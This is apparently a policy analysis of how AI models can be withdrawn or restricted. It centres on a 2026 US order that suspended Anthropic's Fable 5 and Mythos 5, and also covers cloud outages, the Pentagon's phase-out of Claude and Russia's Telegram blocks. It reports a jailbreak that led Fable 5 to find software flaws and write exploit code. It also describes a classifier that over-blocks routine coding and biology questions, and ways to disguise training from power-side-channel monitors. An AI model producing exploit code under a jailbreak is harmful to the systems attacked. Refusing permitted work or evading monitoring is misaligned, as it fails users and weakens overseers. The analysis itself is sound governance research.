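The order took effect at once. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It posted a status notice about three and a half hours after the letter, according to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). AWS posted its own notice 36 minutes later, saying that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, according to the copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

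| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Glasswing members with access to the previous Mythos model |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list |
| From 1 July | The general public, with a stricter classifier | The listed organisations, with others to follow |

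Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July, after about 18 days, and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

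On AWS, the model came back one route at a time. An engineer at Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude, tried it on the afternoon of 1 July, Japan time. *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that requests through Bedrock's US route worked, but the worldwide route returned errors and another AWS interface returned a message saying the model did not exist.

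### Why Commerce acted and why Anthropic objected

Lutnick's letter cited laws on technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but did not explain why these models were dangerous. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) lists the reported reasons: fear of cyberattacks, unauthorised Chinese access, and a warning from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

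Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for the government's case. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. When it later tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to prevent every jailbreak. It agreed that the government should be able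 to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the order removed very little of the ability that Amazon had demonstrated, because a foreign hacker who lost Fable 5 on Friday evening could do the same work with Opus 4.8, which stayed online. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and tested only one jailbreak, and officials may have been more worried about the next one. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. Nobody had found a complete one by 30 June.

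The government has published less evidence than Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that makes such assessments. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Both accounts may be true, because strong safeguards can still be inadequate for a sufficiently dangerous model. Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

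### One underlying model, two products

Cutting off the two products by name worked without disrupting others. AWS told customers that its other models, including Opus 4.8, were unaffected, and GitHub listed Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 as still available in Copilot.

The suspension may have affected Opus 4.8. IsDown lists elevated errors on that model beginning 73 minutes after the suspension notice, as might happen if Fable 5's users had all switched to it at once. But the notice about the errors did not give this as the cause, and Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on 8 June, before Fable 5 was released.

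Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much harder to separate from each other because they use the same underlying model. Amazon's jailbreak defeated Fable 5's safeguards, so an order might have named only Fable 5. Mythos 5 would then have kept running with fewer safeguards, though for far fewer customers. Commerce's order named both. If the two share one stored copy of the weights, withholding the decryption key would stop both, but the gateway can still block either one by name.

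The partial return on 26 June used this difference. Anthropic could run the underlying model for approved Mythos 5 users while the public still had no access to it as Fable 5.

### What customers lost

Netlify, a company that hosts websites, passes its customers' requests to AI models through a gateway. On 13 June it reported that requests to Fable 5 were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident as resolved two days later, but Fable 5 did not come back for another 16 days. An incident's listed duration can therefore be a poor guide to how long customers went without a model.

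Security companies were among those most affected. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. CEPA, a think tank that studies relations between Europe and the United States, argues that an order meant to stop cyberattacks hurt the people who defend against them. This is plausible because Mythos 5's customers were almost all defenders by design, but neither account quantifies the harm.

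Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the US government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its complaint that it "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked a judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement.

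Legion called the harm "existential", a strong claim given that the tool had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. But Legion's situation does show how hard it can be to tell targets from bystanders. The order covered some of its programmers, who are Canadians working in Canada, while its American staff lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from users the order covered.

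### Sorting users by nationality

The danger the government described does not depend on nationality, since an American can also use a jailbroken model to attack a power company. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order singled out foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. Export law governs what leaves the country or passes to foreigners, so an order under it has to be written in terms of exports or foreigners.

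Commerce also had to treat the use of a model as an export, which is disputed because the weights of a hosted model never leave the operator's servers. Rozenshtein points out that controls on the weights alone would not have applied to ordinary users. They would have covered Anthropic's foreign staff, including some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Commerce could reply that a competitor might question a model often enough to train a copy from its answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from them.

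The order targeted foreigners' use of the two models. By that measure, the residual share was probably close to zero once the hosts had acted. The collateral share was 100 percent among Americans who used those models. It was much lower if the bystanders include everyone who used other Claude models, but the public figures don't show how much lower. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that description doesn't include how many had used it or how many were American.

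An invented example shows what Anthropic might have gained by trying a narrower restriction. Suppose 1,000 people use the two models. Of the 600 who connect from abroad, 10 are Americans, and of the 400 who connect from the United States, 30 are foreign nationals. The order therefore targets the 620 foreign nationals and should leave the 380 Americans unaffected. In the last row, 2 percent of the foreign nationals get through with someone else's account, and a quarter of the Americans fail the check or refuse to take it.

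| Action (all figures invented) | Foreign nationals who keep access | Residual share | Americans who lose access | Collateral share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw both models | 0 | 0% | 380 | 100% |
| Block connections from abroad | 30 | 5% | 10 | 3% |
| Check everyone's nationality | 12 | 2% | 95 | 25% |

If another 9,000 people use only Anthropic's other models, there are 9,380 bystanders, and the collateral share of withdrawing both models falls from 100 percent to 4 percent.

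Blocking by location does surprisingly well in the example, and Anthropic could probably have done it quickly. It would do worse in practice, because people can disguise their location. But the main obstacle was legal, because the order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States. Each of the 30 who kept access would be a possible violation. A company that faces criminal penalties if foreign nationals keep access, but none if permitted users lose it, has good reason to withdraw the product from everyone.

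### What a nationality check would involve

Anthropic already had an identity check for some Claude features. Users send a photo of an official document and a live selfie to Persona, an outside company. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* lists driver's licences among the accepted documents. Foreign residents of the United States can also hold these, so the check can confirm a user's identity without confirming their nationality. Passports alone would not be enough either, because lawful permanent residents may use the models but carry foreign passports. Anthropic would also need to collect and verify residence papers.

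Many users never log in to Anthropic because their employer's software sends requests with the employer's access key. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for affected companies from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that the order could cover foreign employees and contractors who use a model indirectly, through an internal tool or an autonomous agent. To keep Fable 5 in Copilot for Americans, Anthropic would have had to rely on GitHub to know each programmer's nationality, and GitHub might have had to ask the programmer's employer. If an agent runs unattended overnight, someone must also decide whose nationality counts.

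Privacy was another obstacle. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* reports that it would have been difficult to restrict access by nationality "while also preserving privacy". Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* states that, under the existing arrangement, Persona keeps the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can view the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

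A more private version might have Persona send Anthropic only a yes or a no. But Persona would still hold identity documents for millions of Americans whom the order was not meant to affect, and some users already distrust it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* reports that researchers found Persona checking people's biometric data against government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped a plan to use Persona.

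Preparing such a check in advance would have allowed a narrower response to the June order. It would also have required collecting documents from everybody before any order existed, and a later order might have used a different dividing line.

### A list of approved organisations

Anthropic could separate organisations more easily because Mythos 5 went only to named customers, one of which it had already cut off. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, was among roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in early June. Days before the export order, the White House told Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access to Mythos over alleged ties to China. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post source who said that access ended immediately.

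The shutdown was narrow and apparently quick, but according to WIRED's source, the episode helped convince White House officials that they could not trust Anthropic to safeguard its most advanced technology. The Americans had been similarly wary of Europe's promise to control who could use Galileo's PRS.

When the Commerce Department let Mythos 5 return, it chose for itself which customers could use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which waived the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the department approved more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

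The list made access to Mythos 5 depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality, so a Canadian at a listed company could now use the model but an American at an unlisted one could not. Anthropic no longer had to verify anyone's citizenship. It only had to reopen the accounts of the listed organisations, which could decide which employees to let in.

The letter left Fable 5 under the original order. Foreign employees of a listed company could therefore use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which had more. This makes sense if Commerce was relying on the organisations to behave well, because Fable 5 was for the public and had only its safeguards to prevent misuse. A list of approved organisations would be much harder to draw up for a public product.

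Even approved organisations could not count on keeping access to the model, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list did not include Glasswing's foreign partners, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to restore their access.

### Blocking requests instead of people

Fable 5 returned to the public with a new classifier that targets the behaviour described in Amazon's report. If the classifier detects such a request, it blocks Fable 5 from answering, notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. This is the narrowest restriction in the episode because it applies to individual requests, so a user who is blocked on one question can still use Fable 5 for the next.

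That figure implies a residual share of under 1 percent, but only for one known technique. An unreported jailbreak may succeed much more often. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could also find the flaws in Amazon's report, so sending blocked requests to that model doesn't necessarily keep the answers from users.

The collateral share is the harmless requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, including justified blocks. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would wrongly flag more routine coding and debugging requests. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that the model was refusing basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks more than before. They lost less than in June because they still got an answer from Opus 4.8.

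False alarms matter so much because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and the operator makes its classifier stricter so that it catches 99 of them instead of 95. If the false alarm rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, the classifier stops four more harmful requests but diverts about 10,000 more harmless ones. The change could be justified if one of those four requests would have shut down a hospital, but it might not be if all four would have produced information that is easy to find elsewhere.

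Anthropic chose to accept many false alarms. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still produces nothing dangerous. It made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Filtering requests spares users from proving their nationality, but it also reduces their privacy. To detect attacks spread over many requests, Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, even when customers use the models through other companies' platforms. Prompts and answers from GitHub's other Claude models are not retained, so companies that used Copilot had to switch Fable 5 on explicitly, which meant acknowledging that Anthropic would store their programmers' conversations with it.

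## What else fails when a model or its host goes down?

Anthropic's other models kept running when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But some shutdowns can disable software that other models also need, break products built on the unavailable model, or send its users to another model that doesn't have the capacity to serve them.

### Losing the control plane

Cloud services depend on a control plane, shared software that manages identity, configuration and routing. When it fails, many of those services can fail too, as operators have documented in detailed reports on past accidents.

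Google's control plane includes a program called Service Control, which checks that each request is authorised and within the customer's quota. In May 2025 engineers added a new kind of quota check. They released the code one region at a time as a precaution, but nothing triggered the new check, so they didn't discover that a blank field would crash the program. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. According to Google's incident report, reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), the system copied the policy around the world within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

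Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had its own off switch, which they had applied everywhere within 40 minutes. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded their shared database, and one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's status page had also gone down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice.

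Machines already running on Google Cloud were not directly affected, according to BTW Media. Customers had trouble with actions that the control plane had to authorize. GitLab, which hosts software projects, recorded 2 hours and 56 minutes of disruption in its *Incident Review*. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) puts the whole incident at almost seven and a half hours.

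Amazon's failure on 19 and 20 October 2025 took longer to repair. It began with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other cloud services use. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses. One program writes plans listing the database's current addresses, and three copies of another program apply the plans by updating DNS. Amazon runs three copies so that the system can keep working if one fails.

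That night one copy ran late and replaced a new plan with a much older one. A second copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the one that had just gone into use. As a result, the name of the database in Northern Virginia no longer led to any address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* puts the start at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and the database's recovery at 2:40 a.m. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., about 14 and a half hours after it began. Repairing the original fault took about a fifth of that time.

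Engineers spent most of the remaining time clearing a backlog. Amazon's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. Customers' running servers kept working, but Amazon couldn't start new ones on machines without a lease. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to renew so many leases that its attempts timed out before finishing and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted the management software in stages.

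Some failures also spread to other regions. For about an hour and a half, one common type of login to Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, failed in every region because a defect made Redshift check those logins in Northern Virginia. But AWS reports that customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use those copies.

### One safety filter for every Gemini model

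AI models can also share a safety system. On 27 February 2026, all the Gemini models that Google offers through its cloud API returned errors for almost two hours. Google Cloud (2026) traced the failure to a configuration change in the filtering service that checks requests for all of them. After the change, certain requests caused the filter to lose capacity, and users got overload errors.

Customers who had paid for reserved capacity also got errors, because their reservation covered the models and not the filter, where the bottleneck was. Most of their errors ended about 20 minutes earlier than other customers' did. Switching from one Gemini model to another would not have helped either. The failure also affected other Google products that call Gemini, including two customer-service tools and the AI agent that answers Google Cloud's support requests, according to Google Cloud's *Vertex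 AI Gemini API customers experienced increased error rates* (2026).

An operator could keep the models online by letting requests bypass a broken filter, but that would remove a safeguard from every model at once. Similarly, Google promised after the 2025 outage to redesign Service Control so that requests go through when a check fails. This protects other users, but it would also let through anyone the check was meant to block.

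### Many small copies

Amazon recommends cell-based design, which divides a service into small, independent copies called cells. Each cell has its own servers, data and customers. If an operator divides 10,000 customers equally among 20 cells, a crash in one cell affects 500 of them.

The cells still share a router that directs each customer to the right cell, and they usually run the same code and take their settings from the same place. Google's Service Control had a separate copy and database in each region, much like a set of large cells, but the same faulty policy reached every database.

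Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, had a similar weakness. Its Workers KV service stores settings for many of its other products. Workers KV runs independently at each Cloudflare location, but the locations relied on one central store for data they didn't already hold. Part of that store ran on another company's cloud, which failed on 12 June 2025, minutes after Google's trouble began. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that about 90 percent of requests to Workers KV failed.

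Every request to Workers AI, Cloudflare's service for running AI models, failed throughout the outage, which lasted almost two and a half hours. Workers AI needed Workers KV, a storage service, to find out where to send each request. Hartman and Desai don't describe any fault in the models or chips. *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance*, by Robinson and Trautmann, describes how Cloudflare later rebuilt the storage service.

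The same failure disabled an emergency override in WARP, the Cloudflare software that companies use to route their employees' internet traffic through Cloudflare's network. The override disconnects everyone, but it didn't work during the outage because it depended on Workers KV. An AI operator's off switch could fail in the same way if it relied on the control plane it might have to shut down.

Operators can protect cells from a shared mistake by changing one cell at a time. If Google's blank policy had gone to a single region first, engineers would probably have noticed the crashes before it reached the others, and Google has promised to spread such data more gradually. But an order to disable a model is also a change to the settings, so with 20 cells and a ten-minute wait after each, it would take 3 hours and 10 minutes to reach the last cell. The operator could skip the waits in an emergency,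 but then a badly written rule that matched every model's name would take down all 20 cells at once.

How an operator divides its cells also affects what it can disable. If each cell serves every model to its own 500 customers, closing a cell cuts those customers off from all the models, and stopping one model means changing all 20 cells. Dividing the cells by model makes it easier to stop one model, but brings back the cost of separate pools.

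### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

A dependent service is a product or process that stops working or gets worse when the AI model it calls is withdrawn. The US Defense Department found out how many dependent services it had in 2026, when it decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to remove its models. Claude kept running throughout, but the department and its contractors had to disconnect from it.

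Claude was then the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that Claude summarised intelligence and had no connection to weapons. But CBS News reported that a 6 March memo from Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from important systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare.

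A source close to Palantir, the company that hosted Claude on those networks, told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. The work around the model took much longer, because staff had to disconnect each piece of software that used Claude and any replacement had to pass security reviews. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office on those networks takes months. She also worried that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would miss the different mistakes a new model would make.

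In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products that American operations in Iran were using, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Davies' March memo allowed exemptions where "no viable alternative exists" and the work directly supported national security. Units requesting one had to submit a plan to reduce the risk, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

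### Contractors who didn't know they used it

Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The department later limited the ban to work on defence contracts, so contractors could keep using Claude for civilian clients. Fortune (2026) reported that some had already begun cutting ties by early March. A broad or unclear order can therefore cause disruption that the government later decides is unnecessary.

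The narrower ban was still hard to follow, because a contractor might not know that it depended on Claude. For example, a contractor with no Anthropic account might buy scheduling software from a company that gets its translations from another company, which uses Claude. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) notes that even listing all such uses could be complicated.

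The order also moved slowly down the hierarchy. On 2 April Davies issued a second memo, which restarted the 180-day period and moved the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July, 98 days into the 180. The laboratory gave contractors 23 days to report every use of Anthropic's products and another month to remove the products, though it had apparently warned some contractors earlier.

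On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing military data, had switched months earlier. By 5 October, more than seven months after Hegseth's announcement, the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which also cites the BBC, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

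The department replaced Claude with models from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since any supplier might fall behind its competitors. He also said that Maven's users preferred the new models, but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to present the change as a success. Another official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's general AI platform, which could not run agents or connect to an inbox, so a better model alone would not have made the work as fast as it was at home.

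The courts have treated the designation as two separate cases. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California permanently blocked the wider measures against Anthropic in August but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting from military contracts in September.

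The long phase-out spared most dependent services a sudden loss, but it also left Claude in use for months after the department had called it a risk. In March, Davies warned of "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter" if an adversary exploited weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems. If the danger was that serious, seven months was a long time to tolerate it. The Fable 5 order, by contrast, stopped its target within hours and gave customers no time to find a replacement.

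### When everybody switches at once

A fallback is another model or procedure that takes over when the first is unavailable. It may fail if too many people need it at the same time.

Suppose a company runs three models, each with 20 percent more capacity than it normally needs. Model A serves 50 units of demand on chips that can handle 60. Model B serves 30 with capacity for 36, and Model C serves 20 with capacity for 24. The company stops A, and all of A's users switch to B or C.

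If each model has its own chips, B and C now receive 100 units of demand but have capacity for only 60, so 40 percent of requests fail. If the company can give A's chips to B and C, their capacity rises to 120 and every request gets an answer.

With separate chips, disabling A harms the people who already used B and C as well as A's customers who switch to them. If A's customers split evenly between B and C and the company treats all requests alike, the original users lose 20 of their 50 units, a collateral share of 40 percent. Separation keeps a fault in A from affecting B's chips, but it also prevents B from using A's chips to serve the customers who switch.

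The result depends heavily on how many people switch. Some may wait for A to return, and others may go to another company.

| Share of A's users who switch | Demand on B and C | Requests that fail on separate chips | Requests that fail if A's chips are reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55 | None | None |
| 20% | 60 | None | None |
| 50% | 75 | 15 (20%) | None |
| 100% | 100 | 40 (40%) | None |

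With separate chips, B and C can absorb up to a fifth of A's users. To absorb all of them, B and C would need capacity for 100 units instead of 60, which would raise the company's total from 120 to 160. The company could instead protect B and C's original users by serving them first, but then only 10 of A's 50 units would be served.

Failed requests can make an overload worse because many programs automatically try again. If all 40 failed units come back in the next minute, B and C receive 140 units instead of 100. Engineers reduce this by making each program wait a random time before retrying, which grows with every failed attempt. Service Control lacked this feature in June 2025, which is why its restarting copies overwhelmed their database.

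Reassigning A's chips also takes time, because the weights of B and C have to load first. The chips are free for other work if the company blocks A at the gateway, but not if it cuts their power or investigators need A's machines untouched as evidence. In those two cases, B and C have only their own 60 units of capacity, however flexible the serving system is.

Users who switch services can also overload the one they move to. Hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified military work, and some people urged others to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store. On 2 March 2026 Claude's consumer apps went down while Anthropic was facing what it called "unprecedented demand", according to Carrier Management (2026). Most users who reported problems couldn't log in, and Anthropic applied a fix about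 three and a half hours after its first notice, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude hit by widespread service outage (updated)* (2026). The timing suggests an overload, but neither report shows that new users caused the failure.

On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the power to one of three zones in Google's London cloud region. Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that a failure in one leaves the others working. The building had a second supply, but engineers had disconnected it for repairs. The cable was still live on the far side of the open breaker, so the control system detected a voltage and did not start the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

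Google's systems then moved work to the other two zones, where the sudden demand used up the available capacity. Control software in the working zones also kept calling components in the failed zone and waiting for responses. If three equal zones share a region's work, each can normally use at most two-thirds of its capacity, or the other two won't be able to carry the whole load when one fails. Google's engineers eased the queues by giving priority to customers who had reserved capacity.

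Spare copies did not help when too many of them were in the zone that lost power. Apigee X, a Google service that manages connections between programs, stores its data in three copies and can survive the loss of one. A scheduling error had put two of the three in that zone, and the service returned errors for more than seven hours. Bigtable, one of Google's databases, did much better. Google Cloud reports that customers with copies in several zones and automatic switching turned on moved to the healthy zones, which had enough spare capacity.

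## Can an outsider disable one AI system without its operator's help?

Jamming a satellite's signal doesn't require its owner's cooperation, so the American military could block Galileo over a battlefield without Europe's agreement. It could also avoid jamming the M-code, GPS's military signal, because anyone with the right equipment can tell the two signals apart by frequency.

An outsider can't single out a hosted AI model in this way, because the features that distinguish it from other models, such as its name in a routing table or the key to its weights, are inside the computers of its operator or host. Without access to those computers, an outsider has to target an account, an internet address, a chip or a building, which other models and customers often share.

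Suppose a developer rents 800 chips in a data centre that holds 20,000. It runs the target model on 300 of its chips and its other models on the remaining 500. It also runs the target model on 100 chips rented from a different provider abroad.

| Action (all figures invented) | Whose help the outsider needs | Target's chips that keep running | Other chips that stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model by name | The developer's | 0 | 0 |
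| Close the developer's account at the data centre | The cloud provider's | 100 | 500 |
| Block the developer's internet address in one country | That country's internet providers' | 400 | 0, but users there lose all the developer's models |
| Withhold licences from the 800 rented chips | The licensing authority's | 100 | 500 |
| Cut the data centre's power, including its backup | The electricity company's and the building's staff | 100 | 19,700 |
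| Destroy the data centre | Nobody's | 100 | 19,700, permanently |

Cutting the power instead of closing the account stops 19,200 more chips, all unrelated to the target. It stops no more of the target's own chips, because the 100 that are abroad, 25 percent of the total, keep running either way.

### What a cloud provider can see

Many AI developers rent computers from cloud companies, so a government that gets no help from a developer can go to its cloud provider instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that cloud companies could help regulate AI the way banks help enforce money-laundering law, by checking customers' identities, keeping records, verifying what customers report and cutting off those who break the rules.

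A provider already records who rents which chips and for how long for billing, and measures power use and network traffic to keep the machines working. From these records it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, but it does not normally see the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues therefore rated closing an account as highly feasible and already common, but cutting off a particular model as "currently not possible" unless the provider looks at code or data.

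Those ratings apply to customers who rent bare machines and install their own software. A cloud company that sells a model through its own service can withdraw that model alone, as AWS did with Fable 5 when Anthropic asked. If a developer owns its data centres, a government has no cloud company to approach.

Since 2024 researchers have become better at telling from outside what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 open models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training a model, running a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The chip's owner can falsify the chip's own readings, but can alter the probe's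 readings only by changing the work itself.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training as ordinary use. The best disguise mixed brief updates to a small adapter with long stretches of answering requests. A detector that had seen only other disguises missed it between 12 and 52 percent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the short dip in power when the weights change cut the misses to 2 percent or less. An inspector would still have to get into the building to attach the probe, and the researchers tested only one chip.

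Knowing whether a chip is training or running a model does not reveal which model it is. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites a method called WAVE that distinguishes families of running models with 87 to 93 percent accuracy. WAVE relies on detailed counters inside the chip, which add 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time, so a one-minute job would take 13 to 54 minutes. Even a perfect version might not distinguish Fable 5 from Mythos 5, since both use the same underlying model.

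A provider could inspect what its customers' models read and write, but customers rent their own machines partly to keep that private. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that monitoring content on rented hardware might need advances in confidential computing, which relies on the same protected memory and attestation that can guard encrypted weights. A customer could then prove which model it is running without showing the provider anything else. Because the customer would have to supply the proof, an outsider would again depend on the operator's cooperation or on a rule requiring this proof from anyone who rents chips.

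A developer that loses its account could also move the model to another provider, as Unit 8200 reportedly planned to do with its recordings.

### Russia's two attempts to block Telegram

If the host is abroad or refuses to help, a government can order internet providers at home to block access to the system. Russia tried this in April 2018 against Telegram, a messaging app that had refused to give its encryption keys to the FSB, the country's security service.

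Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, first blocked only Telegram's own internet addresses, according to the independent Russian news site Meduza (2018). When Telegram moved its traffic to Amazon's cloud, the regulator blocked hundreds of thousands of Amazon's addresses, then more than a million of Google's. Within about a day, almost 16 million addresses were blocked, but many Russians could still open Telegram. By 27 April the total was nearly 18 million, according to Meduza's *The Real Russia. Today. Telegram, Telegram, Telegram* (2018).

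Dozens of unrelated services failed during those two weeks. Meduza's *The damage done* (2018) lists cinema tickets, blood-pressure monitors, the rival messengers Viber and Skype, and dental scanners that could not reach their licence servers. Google's test for telling people from bots stopped working for many users, and on 23 April the motor insurers' association sold a quarter as many policies online as usual. Meduza could not confirm that the block caused each failure. Roskomnadzor denied responsibility, but its head admitted in an interview that it had shut down whole networks used by law-abiding companies.

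According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the regulator eventually stopped blocking more addresses because continuing might have paralysed the Russian internet, and in 2020 the authorities let Telegram operate normally again. They then built a better filtering system. A 2019 law requires every internet provider to install boxes that only Roskomnadzor controls. These examine the traffic itself as well as its destination, so they can recognise a messenger by its pattern even after it changes address. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports plans to spend about $186 million on expanding the system, which cannot always keep up with the traffic and sometimes lets blocked sites through.

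The second attempt was much more effective. *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, reports that in early April 2026 only 5 percent of users without a virtual private network (VPN) could reach Telegram. A VPN hides a connection inside another, and at least 40 percent of users had one, so the overall share who could still reach Telegram was far above 5 percent.

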